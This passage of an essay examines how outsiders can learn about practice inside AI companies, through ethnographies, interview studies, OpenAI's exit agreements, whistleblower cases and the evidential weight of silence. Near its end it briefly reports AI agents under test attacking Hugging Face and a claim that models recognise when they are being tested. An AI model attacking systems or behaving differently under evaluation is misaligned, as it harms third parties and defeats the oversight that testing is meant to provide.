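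The engineers also left things out when they described their own jobs. They counted building the system as work but tended to skip much of the talking and organizing that filled their days. Similarly, AI safety testers asked about their jobs might describe designing and running tests but not think to mention the conversation in which they decided that an alarming result was a fluke and reran the test. An ethnographer in the room would hear that conversation, which could matter more than anything in the test's official description.

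Forsythe had better evidence of what the engineers omitted than of the effects of those omissions. A system with a limited set of rules would fail in some cases the rules didn't cover, however closely its builders had watched the specialist. Roy adds that the engineers may have thought of knowledge as rules because rules were all their systems could store. He also notes that other AI researchers had a more careful view. In a 1993 article, Randall Davis and colleagues described any representation of knowledge as a stand-in that has to leave something out. Their view is a good reason not to extend Forsythe's findings to all of AI, but it doesn't show that she was wrong about the laboratories she visited. Roy agrees that the engineers lost and mistranslated some of what the specialists knew.

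### Subjects who can answer back

After Forsythe died in 1997, colleagues collected her work in *Studying Those Who Study Us*. The book reprints James Fleck's critical response to her account of the engineers, together with her reply. AcaWiki's short summary of the book describes the exchange as particularly illuminating because it shows how openly critical she was. Widder wrote in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) that Forsythe's criticism still resonated.

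Forsythe's subjects were also able to object. According to AcaWiki, anthropologists had traditionally had more power than the people they studied and little social contact with them, but Forsythe had less power than her informants and depended on them. Her parents had worked in the same field as her informants. Her subjects could read what she published about them. Some people in medical computing began to do ethnography themselves, and she criticized that as well.

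Readers benefit when the people in a study can dispute it, as Facebook did after the Dublin broadcast, but those objections need checking too. An engineer who insists that the laboratory does take tacit knowledge seriously is making another claim about its practice, and has a reputation to protect. The researcher's field notes could help settle the dispute, but such notes usually stay private. Researchers may also be more cautious when their subjects can affect their next job, and readers of the published book can't see what the researcher left out.

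### An intern's study and a proposed log

Yung-Hsuan Wu's *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (2024) describes a laboratory working with large language models at a Swiss-Maltese nongovernmental organization that trains diplomats from small and developing states. Wu, who was also a paid intern there, visited the laboratory in Belgrade twice between October and December 2023 and joined its meetings online. He recorded meetings and interviews with people's consent, looked at pieces of code, and separated his observations from his interpretations in his notes.

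The laboratory was building a system to transcribe and summarize international conferences and answer questions about them. Wu shows how particular people's ideas shaped its design. The organization's director had wanted since the 1990s to automate the flow of information through a diplomat's work, so the laboratory built a chain of connected models instead of a simple transcription tool. The chain included only steps that the staff could write down as a routine, so it left out things a human reporter might have done, such as emailing a speaker to clear up a confusing remark.

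The staff then had to decide what a good summary was. A linguist taught them to divide conversations into questions and answers, and a debater taught them to divide answers into key points and supporting facts. The organization's lead reporter, who had covered one of the conferences for years, mainly wanted to know what was new. Each view was reasonable, and the system would have turned out differently if the laboratory had asked other people.

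Wu's third example is about accuracy. The laboratory's manager worried that the chatbot would quote statements without their context. For example, Donald Trump saying there should be a wall on the southern border could be official American policy or a personal opinion, depending on whether he was president at the time. The chatbot searched for passages similar in meaning to the question, so it could easily confuse the two. It had a button that showed users the passages behind an answer, and in December the staff began testing better ways of finding relevant passages.

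The manager described all this as a performance problem and never as an ethical one. Wu concludes that every design decision is both technical and ethical. That is too broad to be much use, because an observer would still need another way to choose which decisions to write down. It seems right to conclude, more narrowly, that someone who searched the laboratory's records for words like "ethics" or "harm" would have missed a discussion about misleading users.

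Wu proposes that laboratories admit researchers to keep what he calls ethnographic audit trails. An ordinary audit trail logs the steps taken to develop a system. For example, version control software records each change to the code, and Meta published a chronological log of how it trained a language model called OPT. In Wu's version, a social scientist working in the laboratory would keep a second chronological log of the alternatives that developers considered, the people they consulted and the reasons for their choices. Auditors could later use this log as evidence, and the researcher would also present findings to the developers from time to time to encourage them to discuss ethics.

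At an AI company, a log like this could record planned release dates, and the arguments about them, before hindsight changed how people remembered them. But Wu's two aims partly conflict, because a researcher who encourages developers to think about ethics changes the behavior that the log is supposed to record. The encouragement may well be worthwhile, but the log would then describe the laboratory with an ethicist present, and the laboratory could be rather different a year later.

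The method was untested when Wu proposed it. He acknowledges that it would cost more than standard metrics and be harder to apply to many models, and that an ethnographer couldn't record the context of every small change to the code. His own study describes three episodes from a system that had been in development for more than two years. He couldn't publish most of the technical material because it was internal, so readers have to rely on what he chose to include.

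### A longer stay on the payroll

For *Behind the Startup* (2024), the sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky spent 19 months as a participant observer inside a technology startup. He argues that its venture capital investors pushed it to grow as fast as possible, and that managers dealt with the resulting problems by combining software with low-paid human labor. A visitor in any one week could have seen people doing work that customers might have thought was automatic, but it took a longer stay to see managers respond in similar ways to one problem after another and to connect this with what the investors wanted.

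The startup was not an AI laboratory, so the book provides no evidence about safety testing. But it suggests that an observer at an AI company should look beyond the testing team. If investors or rivals set the pace, the reason for a skipped test may lie outside that team, and someone who watched only the team would probably blame the wrong people.

### What 25 interviews recovered

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is a study of ethics work at technology companies, based almost entirely on interviews. Three of the four researchers were at Stanford University and the other was at Google. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former members of teams responsible for AI ethics. Many of those who refused mentioned confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The researchers' only direct observation was about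 40 hours of public talks, conferences and webinars.

They concluded that the companies' policies, practices and outcomes did not match, which organizational sociologists call decoupling. Decoupling can occur when staff ignore a policy or when they follow it without achieving its aim. The companies had published principles and hired people to apply them, but had given those people little authority.

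Interviewees said that product managers controlled the time and money, and often asked for an ethics review only after a model had been trained, when changes would delay the launch. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. An intern the researchers call James had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down. He never saw anyone find such proof. James also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganizing its teams, and he could find nobody to tell him what earlier staff had tried.

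An ethnographer at one company could have described launch pressure there in more detail, but couldn't have shown that staff at several companies complained of it. An observer might also have misunderstood an interviewee called Kate, who rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead told them she wanted to help them make a better product. Someone taking notes in her meetings could have reported that nobody raised an ethical concern. It would be hard to tell without asking them that Kate talked this way as a tactic, while Wu's manager talked about performance because that was how he saw the problem.

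Interviews can also capture what people expected to happen, which an observer might miss. An interviewee called Dave had left a company where he had started the work on AI ethics. He said that if a problem came up close to a launch, he would "basically need to be the whistleblower", and he had realized that he had no real protection.

### What the interviews could not settle

Ali and colleagues didn't observe practice inside the companies or measure outcomes. They write in the abstract that workers "experience an environment" in which policies, practices and outcomes are decoupled. That describes the evidence fairly, but the study can't show how often an ethics team's advice changed a product, or whether the change improved it. Dave said product teams worried that taking such advice would reduce accuracy. He said he hadn't seen that happen, though the teams might remember it differently.

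The clearest example is a director called Siva, who worked outside ethics. He said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, and flatly denied having noticed any ethical problem close to or after a launch. He said such issues rarely came up because the company was well managed. But academics had criticized the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Siva may have been protecting his employer, may never have heard the criticism, or may not have counted it as an ethical problem. These explanations have different remedies. The interview did not establish which was right, but someone who had attended his launch reviews would have had a good chance of finding out.

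The study's sample was also lopsided, since only four of the 25 interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. A few interviewees described a more formal process, in which staff had to assess a product's likely effects at the start and a committee reviewed sensitive cases. Some companies may have had better procedures than others. But the researchers disguised the companies to protect the interviewees, so readers can't compare these accounts with the companies' published policies or with one another.

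### Becoming one of them

In Belgrade, Wu noticed a "skill-to-access ratio": the more programming a researcher can do, the more the laboratory's members trust them and the more they get to see. So the observers with the best view will often be those who have contributed most to the work. Wu drew flowcharts of how panel discussions usually go, based on the handful he had attended, and wrote a script telling a model what to extract from such discussions. He reports this as an example of how one person's experience gets into a system, and is more open about his influence than Festinger and his colleagues were about theirs.

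Little harm could come from a researcher helping to build a tool for summarizing conferences. But a researcher who had helped write a safety test would find it harder to report that the test was poor, and might also stop noticing its faults. Newcomers can see that a practice is odd but not whether it matters, and by the time they know enough to judge, they may have started doing it themselves. Notes from the first weeks are valuable because they record what seemed strange before it became routine.

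Long employment doesn't always have this effect. An anthropologist writing in Anthropology News has worked mostly among scientists and engineers for 36 years, including at an IBM research center in San Jose, and still feels like "the odd person out". The anthropologist also describes using research to challenge conventional views of work. But this is a self-assessment, and someone who had come to share an employer's outlook might not notice.

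Researchers who work openly also have obligations to the colleagues who trusted them. Wu refers to people by their jobs, such as the Director, the Manager and the Reporter. But he cites a book by the Director under the author's real name, so anyone can identify the organization and make a good guess at who the others are. The participants had agreed in writing to the publication of personal details, so he didn't break a promise. Still, an intern would find it hard to publish something that could get one of these people fired. The paper contains nothing like that, and a reader can't tell whether that is because nothing like that happened.

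Some insiders write memoirs instead of research. Kneese (2023), in *Observers Observed*, discusses several by women who felt like outsiders in the technology industry, including the software engineer Ellen Ullman and Anna Wiener, who wrote *Uncanny Valley*. She suggests reading the memoirs alongside workers' inquiries into their own workplaces. Memoirists don't need approval from an ethics board, and they can write about their own doubts more freely than most academics. They also don't have to explain how they chose their scenes, which makes it hard to judge how typical they are.

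### Permission to publish

Large companies have formal ways to control research. *In the Walled Garden* (Scheuerman, 2024) draws on five years of studying technology companies, sometimes as an outsider and sometimes on a temporary contract. The three studies done from outside the companies included 86 workers and more than 400 hours of interviews and observation. Recruiting enough people for a single study took about a year, even with contacts in the industry. One woman who had left her company over ethical concerns had never talked about her time there. "The NDA is really the fear," she said of her nondisclosure agreement.

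Scheuerman found that people were more willing to talk to researchers inside the company, and that even having a company email address helped. But these researchers had to sign confidentiality agreements and submit to the company's reviews, and the company could then intervene at several points.

A company that controls access could also change the question researchers study. Scheuerman and colleagues at one company wanted to measure how content moderators reacted physically to what they saw. The firm that would have provided the moderators refused, because the findings might expose it to legal claims and a leak would be embarrassing while the press was covering moderators' wellbeing. It later approved a study of moderators' opinions using interviews, surveys and card sorting. Nobody falsified anything, and the second study may have been sound, but a physical measurement could have shown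 harm that moderators didn't report or weren't aware of. A reader of the second study alone wouldn't know that the firm had refused the first.

A company could also block access to people. Scheuerman wanted to interview workers who labeled data for a large technology company. Colleagues there asked its lawyers and data teams how to do this and learned that the workers' contracts ruled out interviews, even by the company's own researchers. Companies could also control the results of research. One eventually took back the data from a project that Scheuerman had published with its permission. Another study, on the importance of identity characteristics in computer vision, remained unpublished because Scheuerman didn't have permission and colleagues at the company had no incentive to help.

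These are one researcher's experiences, so they can't show how often companies block a study. But if companies are more likely to block studies that make them look bad, the published research as a whole will be too favorable, even if every published study is accurate. Reading the published studies carefully can't correct this bias, because it comes from the studies that are missing.

Scheuerman advises researchers to sign the agreement if they must, ask colleagues inside the company what they can safely publish, and write up the results quickly in case they lose the data. The advice is realistic, but following it usually means hiding the company's name. Scheuerman also suggests that companies and researchers agree on exceptions to confidentiality. The best time for researchers to ask for these is before they sign, while they can still decline. They could ask for a time limit on the company's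 review and the right to say publicly whether the company had removed anything.

Researchers can also study AI in places they can enter without an AI company's permission. Ranjit Singh, who directs a research program at the nonprofit Data & Society, has been following scientists' judgments about AI through laboratory meetings, draft papers and tool demonstrations, as he explained in the organization's *The Craft of Science with AI* (2026). Fieldwork like this could show how scientists decide whether to trust an AI tool, but not how the tool's maker tested it.

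### Not knowing what one has missed

Even an insider who can publish freely has seen only part of the organization. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers at large technology companies whether they had heard of an AI ethics team at their company. Six replied, and only one had. Nobody seems to have been hiding these teams, but in other cases people deliberately withhold access. Scheuerman's contacts, for example, wouldn't introduce their clients because they had to "protect our customers". Some companies didn't track how clients used their systems, so there were no records for an insider to find.

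*You can't report what you don't know*, an essay in the journal *ephemera*, describes deliberate secrecy in much more detail. It draws on an ethnographer's open study, begun in January 2019, of French yellow vest activists who blocked warehouses and opened highway toll gates, often illegally. To guard against informers, a few organizers kept the target and date secret from everyone else until the day of the action. The activists reasoned that people can't tell the police what they don't know. A company that divides up knowledge to stop leaks relies on the same logic, though its employees risk their jobs rather than jail.

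The essay distinguishes several kinds of ignorance. Sometimes the ethnographer didn't know there was anything to find out, and learned only months later that some activists had formed secret subgroups. At other times the ethnographer knew a plan existed and agreed to go along without hearing it, as with one toll-gate protest where the police were already waiting. The ethnographer also avoided some knowledge on purpose, turning down invitations to actions that seemed too risky and later wondering whether that had been a mistake.

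The ethnographer needed about six months to meet more members of one secret group, and getting closer to them brought new obligations. The main contact wanted personal information in return for details, and threatened to make the ethnographer's life "a real nightmare" if the research ever put the group at risk. The ethnographer then had to keep secrets from other activists, and pretended not to know things when they asked. To keep the group's trust, the ethnographer let members read extracts from the field notes and invited one of them to try to hack the computer that held the notes.

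An embedded researcher at an AI company would face milder versions of these choices. A manager might offer to explain a safety incident on condition that the researcher didn't write about it. Accepting would help the researcher understand everything else they saw, but they couldn't publish the important things they learned about the incident. If they refused, they would still be free to write about it if they could find out what happened from someone else. The yellow vest study can't show which choice works better in a company, where lawyers would probably also have a say in what the researcher could publish.

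The first kind of ignorance is the most dangerous for readers, because researchers can't warn them about gaps they haven't noticed. Outside investigators a company invites in have the same problem if they don't know which records to ask for. Researchers can at least list the gaps they know about, such as meetings held without them and documents they asked for but never received. An ethnographer who writes that no test result delayed a release during their stay should also say how many releases there were and how many release meetings they attended.

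## OpenAI's exit agreements and who is able to speak

Nobody can list the employees who saw something wrong and kept quiet, whereas ethnographers can tell readers which meetings they missed. In May 2024, leaked contracts showed why some former OpenAI staff might have kept quiet. The company had told departing employees that they could lose money they had already earned, in some cases millions of dollars, unless they promised never to criticize it.

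### The terms

OpenAI often paid its staff mostly in equity, a share in the company's ownership. Equity "vests" on a schedule, and employees usually assume that nobody can take it back once it has vested. But OpenAI was a private company, so staff could turn their equity into cash only when the company held a tender offer, which let current and former employees sell.

The journalist Kelsey Piper broke the story on May 17, 2024. In a passage that Willison quotes, Piper wrote that the exit agreement barred people from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post, reproduces a clause against disparaging statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A former employee who wanted to tell a reporter about a rushed safety test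 would have had good reason to worry about that clause.

Piper's second report for Vox, on May 22, described how OpenAI got departing employees to sign. A letter in the exit papers gave them 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested equity. In two cases the papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks to review them, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". After another refused to sign and found a lawyer, OpenAI sent new papers in which it threatened to exclude him from future tender offers. He would have kept his equity but might never have been able to sell it. A California employment lawyer told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

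### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's response

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, left without signing the exit agreement. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helps insiders at AI companies find legal advice, says he risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it had never canceled anyone's vested equity, so he probably didn't lose the money, but he couldn't have known that when he refused to sign. By his own account, he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining, so he could call the company reckless but couldn't publish confidential information to support the claim.

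CEO Sam Altman apologized the day after Piper's first report. He wrote that the clause should never have been in OpenAI's documents, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". In a leaked message, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon told staff that the clause dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

The documents Piper published on May 22 made these apologies harder to accept. Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline. On April 10, 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held OpenAI's equity. Those papers allowed OpenAI to cancel the vested equity of people who didn't sign a release, and to decide who could take part in tender offers. Altman and other executives took questions from staff on May 22, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

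OpenAI then promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing clauses, unless the obligation was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that this covered "a majority" of past employees. The exception could matter out of proportion to the number of people it affects, because senior staff seem more likely to have negotiated mutual terms and would also know more about decisions about model releases. OpenAI didn't promise to include everyone in tender offers, though a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell and that the company didn't expect this to change.

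Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people signed. AIWI repeats a figure of more than 500 from a post on the forum LessWrong, but the leaked papers show only the terms. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted just seven people who had said publicly that the terms didn't apply to them. Such statements are useful because outsiders can then tell whose silence is voluntary.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

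On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them were from OpenAI. They asked companies to make four commitments:

- not to forbid or punish criticism about risks, including by withholding vested equity
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body
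- to let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

The signatories agreed that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should try it first. They thought ordinary whistleblower protections were too weak because these focus on illegal acts, and many of the risks they worried about weren't yet regulated.

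The list of signatories is evidence about who could speak. All five people from OpenAI who gave their names had already left the company. Its four current employees signed anonymously, as did two former employees. This was less than two weeks after OpenAI had begun releasing people from the agreements. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while still employed at one of these companies.

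The letter is much weaker evidence about safety testing, since it mentions no particular model, test or date. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* questioned this lack of detail. Confidentiality agreements could explain it, but the signatories may also have had nothing specific to report. Kokotajlo went further in a *New York Times* interview, saying that OpenAI's leaders were "recklessly racing to be the first", but that is a judgment about the company's culture and motives.

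### What the documents proved and what rested on testimony

The documents prove that OpenAI threatened people's vested equity to get them to sign, but they don't show why. Lawyers who wanted the strongest possible terms might have written the same contract as executives who wanted to hide safety problems.

They also leave open whether Altman lied about the clause. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reports that one of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about knowing of the agreements. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor. The larger problem is that, in the passage The Decoder quotes, Markov says he reached this view from the "course of events", in which Altman denied knowing and documents with Altman's signature then came out. Anyone could read that evidence, so Markov's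 inference from it doesn't corroborate it. The signature shows that Altman had the chance to read the clause, but chief executives do sign long documents unread. An email in which Altman discussed the clause before May 2024 would come much closer to settling whether he lied.

Kokotajlo's claim about departures is easier to test, at least in principle. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. To check the fraction, someone would need a staff list and an agreed definition of who counted. Later testimony supports the general trend. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee called by Musk's lawyers at the May 2026 trial, testified that OpenAI had closed two teams that worked on the risks of advanced AI (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Team members could look for other jobs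 in the company, but Campbell saw none that would allow the same work, and left. She said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products.

The best-supported claim about practice is that Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Campbell testified to this, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope (2026)*. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 and later confirmed that they had. Microsoft's confirmation is strong corroboration because the company had no reason to invent the story and had previously said the opposite.

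It also supports a narrower conclusion than critics might like. Microsoft made the release, reportedly against OpenAI's advice. Campbell said this model posed no huge risk, but that the company needed to show it followed its safety process reliably. The board member Tasha McCauley learned of the release only when an employee mentioned it after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't brought it up. The published accounts don't make clear when Altman learned of it, so they can't show that he was hiding it.

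In 2023 OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to its superalignment team, which was meant to find ways to keep very powerful AI under human control. Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a *New Yorker* investigation in which four people who worked on or closely with the team put its real share at between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, complained to the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, who reportedly replied that the commitment had never been realistic. The pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured, so any later purchases could explain part of the gap, and records of who used which machines could show how much. The researchers also believed that OpenAI kept its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

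Claims about Altman's honesty are the hardest to check. McCauley told the court that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and that it was hearing about a toxic culture in which others copied such behavior. McCauley knew first-hand about the board's doubts, but the account of the culture came partly from senior staff. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and former director Helen Toner to challenge Altman's credibility.

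Sutskever had also collected about seventy pages of Slack messages for the board, and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, had kept notes. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) points out that both men went on to found rival companies. Such records are better evidence than memories, but a private note is one person's version of a meeting, and an official record can also be wrong. The New Yorker found notes from an early OpenAI board vote that record a director, Holden Karnofsky, opposing a new corporate structure. The minutes that OpenAI produced list him as abstaining, and several employees remember it that way.

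Witnesses in court face cross-examination, unlike the people who signed the 2024 letter. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of xAI, the AI company Musk had founded. But Musk's lawyers chose which of OpenAI's critics to call. One of their witnesses, the nonprofit governance expert David Schizer, said that a board should not accept a chief executive releasing GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and telling others that none was required, but he was assuming the lawyers would prove this had happened. Someone who read only that Schizer had criticized the release could mistake his opinion for evidence that it had happened this way.

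The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk had accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. The verdict therefore doesn't decide whether Altman knew about the equity clause or how much computing power the safety researchers got.

### Twenty-two published cases

In March 2026 AIWI published a collection of cases from AI and technology companies. It had identified more than 70 and wrote up 22, of which 16 are anonymous. The other 6 involve Kokotajlo (with the other Right to Warn signatories), Frances Haugen of Facebook, Timnit Gebru and Jack Poulson of Google, Shane Jones of Microsoft, and Lukasz Krupski of Tesla.

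AIWI concludes that insiders usually complain inside the company first and go outside when that fails. Four of its six named cases fit this pattern, and for the other two, Haugen and Kokotajlo, it lists only outside channels. The personal outcomes vary widely. Three of the six founded organizations, and Jones still works at Microsoft. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed.

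AIWI also reports that every named case had an effect on the company. However, it counts greater public scrutiny as an effect, and it would probably never have heard of a case that drew no scrutiny. The collection wouldn't include an employee whose warning had no effect and who then signed an exit agreement and left.

The anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026. AIWI sees several patterns in them: companies cutting safety work, failing to protect children, selling to governments before internal oversight had caught up, and discouraging leaks. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* shows that the evidence varies widely from case to case.

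| Reported claim | Sources, according to AIWI | Other support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's rules let chatbots have "sensual" chats with children | One employee | The 200-page document, which Meta confirmed and revised |
| OpenAI cut safety testing of its main models from months to days | Eight people familiar with the testing | AIWI says that the outside tester METR corroborated it |
| OpenAI became reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms | Four people | An internal message from an executive |
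| Users asked xAI's Grok chatbot for child sexual abuse material | More than 30 workers | xAI had filed no reports with the main US clearinghouse in 2024 |
| OpenAI used a special ChatGPT to trace leaks | One person | None |

The number of sources is a poor guide to how much an account establishes. One Meta employee with a document established more than several people could have from memory, because Meta had to say whether the document was real. The xAI accounts had a different strength, because more than 30 workers had handled the material themselves and are unlikely all to have misunderstood it. However, the filing record in the table covers the year before their accounts appeared.

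AIWI attributes six of the sixteen anonymous cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, but its own list has seven and six. Some of the "insiders" didn't work for the company concerned, such as a former Pentagon contracting official who spoke about xAI. Another of the anonymous cases had sources that included nonprofit leaders and an OpenAI employee, all of whom gave their names. AIWI also says that anonymous cases in one year outnumbered the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade. That doesn't show a rise in anonymous reporting, because AIWI has no count of anonymous cases for the earlier years.

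The most serious limitation is how AIWI checked its accounts. It asked the whistleblowers to review, comment on and endorse their case studies, though not all replied, and it contacted none of the companies. Whistleblowers would probably correct errors that made them look bad, but might miss errors that made the company look worse. The collection includes some company responses from the original news stories, but no point-by-point reply like Facebook's to the Dublin allegations. AIWI also hopes that other insiders will read the cases before deciding whether to speak, so it has a reason to choose cases in which speaking made a difference.

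The collection therefore works best as an index to stories that readers can follow up one by one. It can't show how common any of these practices are, or which company is worst. OpenAI may appear so often because it has more problems, more employees willing to talk or more reporters looking into it.

### Tracing leaks

The leak-tracing story came from a single anonymous source. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, citing The Information, reports that when an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives it to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and staff's Slack messages and emails. The system reportedly finds the files or channels that contained the published information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

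If the report is right, the tool would make some leaks much riskier than others. A memo sent to 2,000 people leaves far more suspects than an argument in a meeting of five. Employees who understood this would be more willing to pass on widely shared documents than details of a small release meeting, where somebody may have overruled a test result. The tool could also deter leaks without catching anyone, as long as employees believed it worked. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information may also have deterred leaks.

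### What silence tells outsiders

Agreements and leak tracing reduce the number of reports and change how much outsiders can learn when no report comes. A calculation can make the second effect clearer. Its numbers are illustrative and don't describe OpenAI or any other company.

Suppose a company has 200 staff. If it has a serious safety problem, each person has a 0.5% chance of speaking out. If it doesn't, each still has a 0.1% chance, because people can be mistaken or hold a grudge. If everyone decides independently, the chance that at least one person speaks out is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, where *p* is each person's chance. This is 63% if there is a problem and 18% if there isn't.

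The likelihood ratio compares those two chances. A report is about 3.5 times as likely if there is a problem as if there is none, so hearing one should multiply an outsider's odds that the problem exists by 3.5. Silence has a ratio of about 0.45, so it should cut the odds by more than half. Suppose exit agreements reduce both individual chances to a fifth of what they were, to 0.1% and 0.02%.

| | Without agreements | With agreements |
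| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of at least one report if there is a problem | 63% | 18% |
| Chance of at least one report if there is no problem | 18% | 4% |
| Likelihood ratio of a report | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Likelihood ratio of silence | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Probability of a problem after a report, starting from 50% | 78% | 82% |
| Probability of a problem after silence, starting from 50% | 31% | 46% |

With the agreements in place, an outsider can learn almost nothing from silence. A company with a serious problem now has an 82% chance of facing no public complaint, up from 37%. The few reports that do get out are slightly stronger evidence than before, because false alarms have become rare too.

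The slight gain depends on the agreements deterring true and false reports equally, which they may not do. An employee with a well-documented concern may also have read the contract carefully, while an angry colleague may not care what it says. If agreements cut the first rate to 0.1% and left the second unchanged, reports would be equally likely with or without a problem, so outsiders would learn nothing from them.

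The calculation also assumes that all 200 people could notice the problem. In a compartmentalized company, perhaps only ten could. If the other 190 speak out at the 0.1% rate whether or not there is a problem, then even without exit agreements the ratio for a report falls to about 1.2 and the ratio for silence rises to about 0.96. It therefore matters a great deal whether the person who speaks was one of the ten.

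The least realistic assumption is that employees decide independently, since colleagues talk to each other. If exactly three of the 200 spoke out at the original rates, each for their own reasons, the ratio would be about 57. If instead one person decided to speak and then persuaded two friends, who would have joined in whether or not the concern was sound, the three reports would be about as strong evidence as one, with a ratio of a little over 2. Group loyalty also weakens the evidence from silence. If the staff formed 20 groups of ten that always spoke or stayed quiet together, and each group had the same chances of speaking as a single person did before, the ratio for silence would be about 0.92.

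Speaking together can also improve the evidence. Colleagues who compare notes may discover that one of them misunderstood a test result, and an employee who wouldn't risk speaking alone may do so with others. It still helps to know what each person saw before they started talking to one another. The thirteen Right to Warn signatories all signed a single text, some by name and some anonymously, so an outsider can't count them as thirteen separate observations. Four of them still worked at OpenAI, and separate accounts of what each had seen there would have been much stronger evidence.

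## What Jacob Coxon and Blake Lemoine saw and what they inferred

Four people who still worked at OpenAI signed the Right to Warn letter anonymously. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and warned that AI could kill everyone, colleagues who still worked there publicly agreed with him under their own names. His warning reached far more people than earlier ones, but it was mostly about what AI might do in the future and included very little that he had seen at work. Blake Lemoine, who said in 2022 that Google's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, published pages of direct evidence, but it couldn't support his conclusion.

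### Coxon's job and his warning

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of text. He had done this for three years, mostly at OpenAI. A reporter who interviewed him said on the public television station TPT that he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been there four months and had left two months before any of his equity vested. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, in a reply reproduced in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026), said he had been there only six weeks. Even in four months, Coxon can't have seen many of Anthropic's release decisions, and he wasn't on a safety team.

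Giving up the equity is good evidence that he was sincere (although he kept his equity in OpenAI), but it isn't evidence that he was right.

Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, accusing them of "gambling with our lives". In later posts, quoted by the blogger paddo in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), he said the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also told Axios that the danger was evident in recent cyber incidents, which included an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake.

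On October 5 Coxon testified before the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. He appeared voluntarily, while the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner testified under subpoena, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*.

### His claims, one by one

| Claim | Where he made it | Kind of claim |
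| --- | --- | --- |
| AI now produces most of the labs' code, and employees have stopped checking it closely | Testimony | Practice he could have witnessed |
| People inside the labs commonly talk of "crunch time" and the "endgame" | Interview | Witnessed |
| He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors | Interview | Witnessed, as an absence |
| Models know when someone is testing them | Interview | Inference from behavior he had witnessed |
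| People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and executives express more fear in private | Posts | Colleagues' beliefs |
| OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" | Posts | Inference about colleagues' beliefs |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Posts | Inference, and a moral judgment |
| Companies under pressure to race have to cut corners | Interview | Inference, used as a forecast |
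| AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power | Posts | Forecast |
| Events could slip beyond human control by the end of 2027 | Interview | Forecast |
| Humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path | Testimony | Forecast |

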